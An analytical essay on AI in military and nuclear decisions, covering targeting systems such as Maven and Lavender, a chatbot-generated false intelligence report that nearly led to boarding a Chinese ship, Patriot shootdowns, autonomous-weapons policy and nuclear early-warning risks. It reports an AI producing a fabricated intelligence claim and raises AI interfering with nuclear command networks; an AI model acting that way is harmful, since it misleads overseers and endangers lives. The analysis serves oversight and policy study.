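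To test whether the AI was right first, researchers would write several fictional crises and save the model's recommendation for each before anyone played. Every participant would read the same briefing and record a first choice. A random half would then see the model's recommendation, while the others would get the same amount of time to reconsider without it. Everyone would make a final choice before receiving any new facts.

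The model's recommendation should be bad in some of the crises, so that the researchers could also count the people it misled. To judge the choices, they could fix hidden facts in advance, such as whether the opponent would fight to break a blockade, and work out how well each option suited the briefing across the plausible possibilities. Experts who did not know who had made each choice could check the scoring. The researchers would also need to decide beforehand what counted as a match, and report every case.

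If players who reconsidered their choices without the model's advice improved as much as those who had it, the advice would have added nothing beyond the benefit of reconsidering, though the model might still have been right first. Letting some games continue for several turns would show whether advised players reached a good decision sooner than the others.

The main obstacle is finding enough experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good final choices from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 independent decisions in each group. Even Lamparth and colleagues had only 48 teams. Testing experts individually on several short crises each would be more practical, but it would show less about how a committee argues.

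## Targeting systems in use, and weapons that select targets themselves

The United States and Israel already use AI to find targets in war, at a pace that no published experiment has reproduced.

### From sensor data to a strike

The main American system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to classify objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Maven, said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that the colonel who led it wanted "almost an everything app", a digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. The idea was controversial within his team. The armed services already had many digital maps, but his would also recognise targets.

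Suppose a drone films a truck parked under trees. Image-recognition software draws a box around it and labels it a missile launcher. The label appears on a map with other intelligence about the place, such as radio intercepts or older satellite pictures. An analyst reviews this material and decides whether to propose the truck as a target. Other staff check the location against a list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, and estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. Software may then match the target to a weapon, as the tools in DASH-2 did, and a commander approves or refuses the strike.

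Several people can therefore stop a mistake, but they have less time for each target than before. One corps did the work of 2,000 people with 20, and Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one targeting officer could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The shorter time may do no harm if the software only saves the officer from searching for information. But according to the same article, Maven recognised tanks with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for the Army's own analysts, so its labels needed careful checking at the time. Newer versions are probably better, though the Pentagon does not appear to have published comparable figures for them.

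American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, earlier reports described this as the first war in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. In late February, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the investigation found two central failures. Staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share data with each other.

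These findings concern missed information and do not show that AI chose the school. Software should be good at catching missed information. A program could have flagged the mistake if it had access to the note, but without the note it would have passed the mistake on faster. A reviewer who checked the target on the same incomplete map would have found nothing wrong.

### The dispute over Lavender

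Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings to attack, and its Lavender system marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza early in the war. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and one said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

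The Israeli military denied this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of people cleared for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that a strike was lawful.

The accounts may conflict partly because the military was stating its rules and the officers were recalling what they did. But the two sides also disagree about whether officers treated Lavender's output as a list of targets. The approval records could settle this, but the military has not released them.

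If the officers are right about the 20 seconds, automation bias is the obvious explanation, but their account also supports another, which is that commanders had accepted the lists' error rate. The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The army then authorised wide use of the lists without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. On this reading, officers who approved names quickly were doing what their superiors had asked.

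The officers also said that commanders had allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. People set that limit, and more careful use of the software would not have changed it.

The two explanations, automation bias and a decision to accept errors, can both be true. Commanders may also have trusted the 90% figure too much. It came from checking whether a sample of people belonged to an armed group, which does not show that later names were equally accurate or that a strike on any of them would be lawful. The explanations suggest different remedies, though. Training reviewers might reduce automation bias, but it would do little good if commanders had already decided that one error in ten was acceptable.

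### The false report about a Chinese ship

An AI error can also enter a decision before anyone proposes a target. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. The US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

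The claim came from a chatbot. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's story, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

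| Stage | Who was involved | Check that the accounts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the manifest | Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii | None |
| Identifying the cargo | The analyst and a chatbot | None |
| Writing and circulating the report | The same analyst, with AI | None |
| Preparing to intercept the ship | Military officials | None |
| Just before the operation | Unnamed officials | They examined the report and found the error |

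The last check came very late. Four of CNN's sources described the plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). One source thought the false report had "almost started a war".

The sources are anonymous, and that judgment is one person's. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial one. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions, and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command also did not immediately respond. It is also unclear why officials looked again. They may always review intelligence before such an operation, in which case the safeguard worked with little time to spare, or someone may have happened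 to be suspicious, in which case they caught the error by luck.

The report's standard format may have mattered as much as the chatbot's mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated the report as regular intelligence. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more cautious about information from an AI system than from intelligence officers, but they knew when information came from AI. Officials who think a person did the analysis cannot show the same caution. A label saying that AI had identified the cargo would have helped, as would having a second analyst check the conclusion against the manifest before the report went out.

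Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1993, American officials accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One incident involving AI therefore cannot show that AI has made false intelligence more common, though there may well be others. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, chatbots have produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Some officials also said that the rapid adoption of AI is pressuring analysts to produce reports faster, which leaves less time for checking.

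### What the experiments leave out

The experiments on switching test each person on about a dozen cases. A targeting staff may see more than that every day for months. Suppose software recommends 50 targets a day and 10% are wrong. The staff then receives 5 wrong recommendations a day, and the number of wrong targets that forces strike depends on how many of these the reviewers catch.

| Share of wrong recommendations caught | Wrong targets approved per day | Wrong targets approved in 30 days |
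|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 15 |
| 60% | 2 | 60 |
| 20% | 4 | 120 |
| None | 5 | 150 |

The West Point experiment gives a rough idea of where reviewers might fall in this table. Reviewers can approve a wrong recommendation because they switch to it or because they had already made the same mistake. If the cadets' first choices were as accurate as in practice, they were wrong 23% of the time, and they switched to wrong advice in another 8% of trials. They would have approved about 31% of the wrong recommendations, or 1.6 a day. For the matched civilians, the figure is about 66%, or 3.3 a day. Most of these errors would come from the reviewers' own mistakes, so low automation bias alone does not make someone a good reviewer.

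These figures do not apply directly to war. In the aircraft experiment, half the advice was wrong, and people made a first choice before seeing it. In a targeting office, most recommendations may be right, and reviewers usually see the recommendation first. Both differences probably make errors harder to catch in a targeting office, although trained analysts should know their targets better than cadets know aircraft.

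Time also limits how carefully people can check recommendations. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 50 recommendations in about 17 minutes. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, the same list takes almost 17 hours, more than anyone can do well in a day. A commander who wants the whole list checked carefully within a day needs several reviewers, which offsets some of the staff savings from the software.

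Even with enough time, people may check less as they get used to a system. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The users were not tired officers in a war, but fatigue is unlikely to make people more careful.

A second reviewer helps only if they can catch errors the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 60% of the errors. Two reviewers would let through an average of 0.8 of the five wrong targets a day. But if half of the errors come from bad data that both reviewers rely on, neither can catch those, and an average of 2.9 would get through. A third reviewer would reduce this only to 2.7. Giving someone access to different data, such as the note about the Iranian school, would help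 more.

Participants in experiments are also free to reject advice, whereas an officer may have orders to approve a certain number of targets or to accept a known error rate. An officer who expects an inquiry into every wrong strike might follow the software less, as Almog's participants did when they expected a review, but one who has to justify every refusal might approve more targets.

### Lawful strikes in greater numbers

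Shereshevsky and Shany argue that producing targets faster can weaken restraint in war even if each strike is lawful, so catching every wrong target would not answer their argument.

Officers weigh civilian harm against military gain separately for each attack, and the law sets no limit on the total number of attacks. In the past, finding targets took so much work that a staff could find only a few, so it looked for the most important ones. Faster software removes this constraint, so officers can add targets of less and less value.

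Suppose officers expect each strike to kill one civilian and reasonably judge that the military gain justifies it. At the rates in Shereshevsky's comparison, striking every target would kill about 100 civilians a year if people found the targets and about 18,000 if software did, even though officers applied the same standard to each strike.

AI has already sped up the search for targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that its AI had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, while people had previously found about 50 a year. The military attacked about half of the new targets.

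Supporters of faster targeting could reply that hitting more targets sooner may shorten a war and save lives overall. They could also say that existing law already adapts, since a strike on the thousandth minor target usually brings less military gain and so justifies less civilian harm. That is a good reply in principle, but someone reviewing a single target may not know how little a strike on it would add to the others. This is a reason to review the whole campaign as well as each strike, or to adopt the stricter rule on civilian harm that Shereshevsky and Shany have explored.

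At a 10% error rate, people who recommend 100 targets a year make 10 errors, while software that recommends 50 a day makes about 1,825 errors a year. Even if the software's error rate were half that of people, it would make about 90 times as many errors a year. Armed forces that report only the error rate can therefore claim an improvement while the number of people they attack by mistake rises.

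### When a person can only veto

With some weapons, the software chooses a target and fires unless a supervisor stops it. The Patriot missile-defence system has an automatic mode that works this way, because a crew under attack from many missiles may not have time to approve every shot.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three men. On 23 March, an American battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. Britain's inquiry found that the battery had lacked its own data links to other units, which left its crew with a narrower view of the airspace. It also criticised the software's broad rules for classifying missiles.

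On 2 April, another battery tracked what appeared to be a ballistic missile and shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer could have prevented the shot only by realising that the order would cause it.

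The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust its software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to produce an error. The batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every four or five missiles they engaged.

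A veto gives less protection than a requirement for approval because the weapon fires if the supervisor doesn't respond. Suppose a supervisor is too busy to respond 30% of the time and catches 80% of the weapon's mistakes the rest of the time. A weapon that needs approval would fire on 14% of the wrong targets it selects, while one that fires unless vetoed would fire on 44%. However, the weapon that needs approval would also fail to fire at 30% of real threats, which could be disastrous for a ship or base under missile attack. A veto may therefore be reasonable when missiles are the main danger, but it is a poor choice when most of the objects in the sky are friendly.

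People can make the same kind of mistake when the software does not fire by itself. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who had noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an incoming missile. As with the Vincennes, information that contradicted the mistake was available, but the people deciding whether to fire did not act on it in time.

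### Weapons without a final human choice

Nobody approves or supervises an attack by a fully autonomous weapon, so there is no switching to measure. Experiments on switching therefore cannot show that such a weapon is safe, even if they show that cadets handle advice well.

People still make decisions, but earlier. An officer might launch a drone that circles over an area of ten square kilometres for half an hour and attacks any radar it recognises. Before launch, the officer has to judge whether every radar in that area will be a lawful target for the whole half hour. If a civilian radar is switched on after ten minutes, it may be impossible to stop the drone from attacking it. A useful experiment would test how well officers predict what the weapon will do in such situations.

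The weapon itself also needs far more testing than a typical experiment provides. To be 95% confident that it attacks the wrong object in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which forces use it, which is difficult because an enemy will try to deceive the weapon, for instance by placing a decoy beside a hospital.

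Supporters of autonomy can point out that human involvement sometimes worsens a good machine's results. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with it did much worse than the AI alone. If a weapon identifies targets better than its operators do, removing their review could reduce errors.

But an average error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. A hundred drones with the same software may all make the same mistake within minutes, while a hundred reviewers will make partly different ones. The weapons can also be hard to predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts this with a bullet's predictable path, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. A lower error rate would be a strong argument for an autonomous weapon only if its makers could also show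 that rare failures would stay small.

Activists told AP that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. There is little public evidence of how accurate they were.

### American policy and the UN talks

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. This category covers the Patriot's role.

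The rules on human review are weakest for software such as Maven, where that review matters most. The directive does not cover such software, and a source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how having a person in the loop would prevent civilian casualties, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

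In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI by removing barriers and giving AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff, Ynetnews reports. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company. The military has since made agreements with several other suppliers, which limits the effect of Anthropic's refusal.

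A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed instead to spend two years working out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

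UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

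Most countries seem to support binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 wanted them fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. A majority is enough there, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

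Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover systems like Lavender and Maven, because a person approves their recommendations. That would depend on whether states define these weapons only as those that need no human decision or also include systems in which the decision has become a formality. A 20-second approval would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to make the final choice.

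## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

The governments of the United States and China have said that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That control is weaker if the person deciding has only minutes and learns almost everything about a suspected attack from software.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise the leader and carry out or withhold a launch order. AI could help detect a launch, judge what an adversary intends, propose responses and carry out an order.

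### What is known of current use

| Task | Example | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Telling a missile from another bright object in a satellite image | Semi-automated American systems whose output people interpret |
| Judging intent | Telling an exercise from preparations for an attack | American plans to combine intelligence sources, with no confirmed nuclear use |
| Proposing responses | Ranking an alert, talks and retaliation | None confirmed |
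| Carrying out an order | Passing on a launch command | Older automation, but no announced AI that decides to launch |

Automation in nuclear forces is much older than today's AI. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) notes that it already had niche roles in early warning, targeting, launch control and delivery vehicles such as missiles. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision to launch.

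Newer software mostly supports the warning stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such software would start to move from detecting launches towards assessing intent.

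The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military technology, write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Much less is public about other countries. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Governments keep most of this work secret, so the blanks in the table are only weak evidence that nothing is happening.

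A government might also automate a launch for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An opponent may find an automated threat easier to believe because the leader can no longer back down, but that leader also cannot stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. In Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), survey participants consider a Russian nuclear threat, and some read that a computer, rather than President Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey, of about 1,060 British adults, omitted this detail because a real system might well include an override.

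### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given warning period, d the chance that the system detects an attack, and f the chance of a false alarm in a period without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

p·d / (p·d + (1−p)·f)

Suppose a real attack comes in 1 of 100,000 periods, and the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 periods. If a period is a day, there would be one false alarm about every three years and one attack about every 270 years. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The table shows the expected results over ten million periods, which would include 100 attacks.

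| False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Even if software made false alarms ten times rarer, 91% of the remaining alarms would still be false. An officer who had heard about the improvement but not the base rate might trust the next alarm far too much. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly help, because an alarm in the first row would still be only about 1% likely to be real.

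A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is far too high to ignore. It would justify waking people up and checking other sensors, but not firing back.

Checking other sensors helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose that satellites and radar each have the detection and false-alarm rates in the first row. With independent errors, both would give a false alarm in only one in a million periods, and a double alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. But if one in ten of the satellite system's false alarms also caused a false alarm on radar, perhaps because the same program processes both, a double alarm would be only 9% likely to be real. Installing the same AI throughout a warning system could therefore undo most of the benefit of having two kinds of sensor.

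The base rate also changes with politics. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per period, a single alarm in the first row would be about 50% likely to be real. Misjudging an adversary's intent can therefore make a false alarm more dangerous. If software wrongly persuaded a leader that the adversary was preparing to strike, the leader might treat an alarm with a 1% chance of being real as if it had a 50% chance.

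### Petrov and the five missiles

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles, which would explode in perhaps 20 minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning false and did not report an attack. According to Brookings, the sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from unusual clouds.

Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, since such a small strike would do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would provoke retaliation. His argument fits the formula. If only 1% of real attacks would appear as a handful of missiles, but half of all false alarms would, then seeing five missiles makes an attack 50 times less likely relative to a false alarm. An alarm that had a 1% chance of being real before the missiles were counted would then have about a 0.02%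 chance, or 1 in 5,000.

The case shows that a person can use knowledge that a warning system lacks. The sensors reported missiles, but Petrov also considered what an American president would be trying to achieve. The case is weaker evidence that people in general are a reliable safeguard. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, points out that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported a strike. According to Brookings, another officer could also have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. If that had been the American plan, Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

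Software might also have judged the alarm false. Programmers in 1983 could have written a rule that small attacks were unlikely, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and Soviet doctrine might have led them to write the opposite rule. Modern software might also have recognised the reflections and never raised the alarm. Petrov's case therefore supports better detection as well as human judgement.

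Petrov's decision was also only about what to report. Other people would have decided whether to launch, and nobody knows how they would have responded to a report of five missiles.

A different problem arose that November, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. NATO forces practised for nuclear war by loading dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet intelligence could not tell that the warheads were fake, and Soviet forces readied real ones. An American general, Leonard Perroots, realised what was happening and recommended against responding in kind. No sensor had malfunctioned. Both sides saw real preparations but had to judge what they meant. According to Brookings, an AI trained on the doctrine of the time would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert. That is a guess, and Brookings also accepts that a very good AI might have advised restraint, perhaps more reliably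 than some people would.

The Stanley Center worries that an officer today might be less willing to question a warning than Petrov was, because people have become used to relying on computers.

### An experiment with a false warning

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, reports an online experiment that put people in a position like Petrov's. No peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared.

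The 113 participants read about five hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

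One group had no help. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written it to fit the experiment. One of these groups saw assessments that roughly matched what happened in the first four crises. The other saw one clearly wrong assessment among the four, which rated a crisis that looked safe as very high risk.

In the fifth crisis, the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike, although the indicators did not suggest a high risk.

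| Group | People | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| AI with a good record | 35 | 11 (31.4%) |
| AI that had failed once | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |

Tao's summary gives only the percentages and the total, but these are the only group sizes that fit them.

Participants whose AI had always been right were more than three times as likely to launch as those without an AI. They also rated the risk higher, although the AI had drawn on the same 25 indicators that they could read themselves. The AI put the risk at 67%, and participants tended to launch when they thought it was above about 61%, so believing the AI's estimate was enough to lead them to launch, even if they didn't defer to its recommendation to strike.

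The gap between the group with a reliable AI and the group without one was about 23 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41 points. If two of the eleven people who launched had decided not to, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. Tao acknowledges that no group received the same assessment from a human analyst, and people might have followed an analyst with a perfect record just as often. The West Point cadets and the matched civilians switched about as often for human advice as for AI advice. Tao's participants were not nuclear officers. Their average age was 27, 68% reported no relevant expertise, and 9% had a military affiliation.

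Tao concludes that a simulated failure in training protects people against automation bias. The result is encouraging but does not show that these people had calibrated trust, because Tao tested them only on a case where the AI was wrong. Someone who had stopped listening to the AI would have done just as well. Tao could have added a sixth crisis in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that was hard to see in the indicators. If the people who had seen a failure ignored that warning too, the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

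Tao sees reasons why automation bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. Leaders would take more care than survey participants and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under great stress, with thousands of indicators to consider instead of 25, and their staff might have years of good experience with the system. The experiment concerned a preemptive strike on suspicion of an attack. A decision to retaliate after sensors report missiles in the air would allow less time and perhaps involve more pressure to act.

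Tao gave the same crises to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each condition ten times. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched when it had no AI assessment. With an assessment from a reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation cited dangerous-looking warning data and left out the assessment. If one model relies on another's output and its explanation leaves this out, an officer may see two systems agree and not realise that the second has repeated the first. Tao therefore recommends keeping such systems separate and training them on different data.

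### Why tests cannot prove a very low failure rate

Someone deciding how far to trust a warning system needs to know how often it fails. If its failure rate is r, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1−r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nr) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when nr is about 3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

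| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure | Time at one test a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8,200 years |

If testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 tests in total, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

In Tao's experiment, the participants whose AI had a good record had seen it make only four roughly correct assessments before the fifth crisis. A system that is wrong half the time would get four assessments in a row right about 6% of the time, so these participants knew very little about its reliability.

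Engineers can test a system on millions of cases quickly by replaying old sensor data or simulating new data. But cases that share the same weather, sensors and assumptions are not independent, and the results apply only to the kinds of event that the engineers thought to include. If a simulator's designers had never considered sunlight on unusual clouds, a warning system could pass millions of simulated tests without facing the conditions that caused Petrov's false alarm. Earlier results also may not hold after a software update, because they came from a different program.

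The shortage of real examples is more serious for some tasks than for others. Countries test missiles regularly, so engineers have real data on launches. They have far fewer examples of a government preparing a nuclear attack, and none of a leader deciding whether to retaliate against one. Simulated crises are a poor substitute because a model's choices can vary with the rules of the game. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons much more often in games with a fixed last turn.

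The record of false alarms is too short to prove that people are reliable either. If there have been ten serious false alarms since 1945 and nobody launched in response, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that people would launch at such an alarm is about 26%. Even that limit may be too low, because historians probably couldn't have compiled this record if one of the alarms had started a nuclear war. The lack of proof that AI is reliable is a reason to keep it from making launch decisions, but it doesn't show that people make them safely.

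### More time or less

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning hope it will give leaders better information sooner. Agahi describes software that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. The software could also look for unusual readings that reveal a broken sensor, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

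Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. Suppose missiles will arrive in 20 minutes, analysts need eight minutes to assess the alarm, and a launch order takes four minutes to carry out. The leader then has eight minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment to three minutes, the leader would have 13.

However, the armed forces might use the time the software saves to ask for a decision five minutes earlier, so that more of their own missiles could launch before the attack arrived. An adversary who learned of the faster procedure might then shorten its own. Whether leaders get more time to decide would depend on the rules for using the software, which governments are unlikely to publish.

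Deception is harder to deal with. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 measures accidental errors, but an adversary who learned how the software recognises a missile could try to fool it. A nuclear power would usually have more reason to hide its own attack than to fake one, because a fake attack could bring real retaliation. A third country or an armed group, however, might see some advantage in making two rivals think they were under attack. Engineers can look for such weaknesses, but a past error rate is little help in predicting what an intelligent opponent will try next.

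An AI system outside the warning system could also cause a false alarm if its actions were mistaken for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times reports that American and Chinese experts worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. The targeted country might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the intrusion or lost control of its software.

Agahi accepts many of these dangers but still favours using AI to support human judgement. She distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that an AI may lack. This distinction seems right, and it suggests different rules for different tasks. There is a strong case for using software to find faulty sensors, because technicians can inspect the sensor and learn from each mistake. Using software to judge intent requires far more caution,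 because the truth may stay unknown for years and a leader cannot check the assessment from a screen. The case for exclusion is strongest for software that recommends or carries out a launch, because nobody can test it on real decisions or reverse its mistakes.

But AI can still influence the last step even when it is excluded from it. A president who orders retaliation because software has reported 200 incoming missiles controls the decision only in a limited sense. *A Stable Nuclear Future* draws a similar lesson from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, after which Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

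### The promise of human control

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings says that five years of unofficial talks it ran with Tsinghua University helped prepare for the agreement. The United States had already made such a commitment on its own, and Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step.

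The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries can still use AI to detect launches, judge intent and propose responses. Brookings argues that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear weapons, such as the air strikes that Kennedy's advisers considered in 1962.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand is broader than the 2024 agreement because it applies to the systems as well as the decision to launch.

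The countries with nuclear weapons, which would have to change their behaviour to meet the resolution's demand, all opposed it or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted against it, and also against a separate resolution on military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected to the general resolution as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The American vote on the nuclear resolution may therefore reflect hostility to global rules on AI more than a wish to let machines launch missiles.

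New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that May without an agreed document.

In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks published more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times summarises them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning AI from attacking such systems autonomously or deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the term for very different degrees of automation.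 Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

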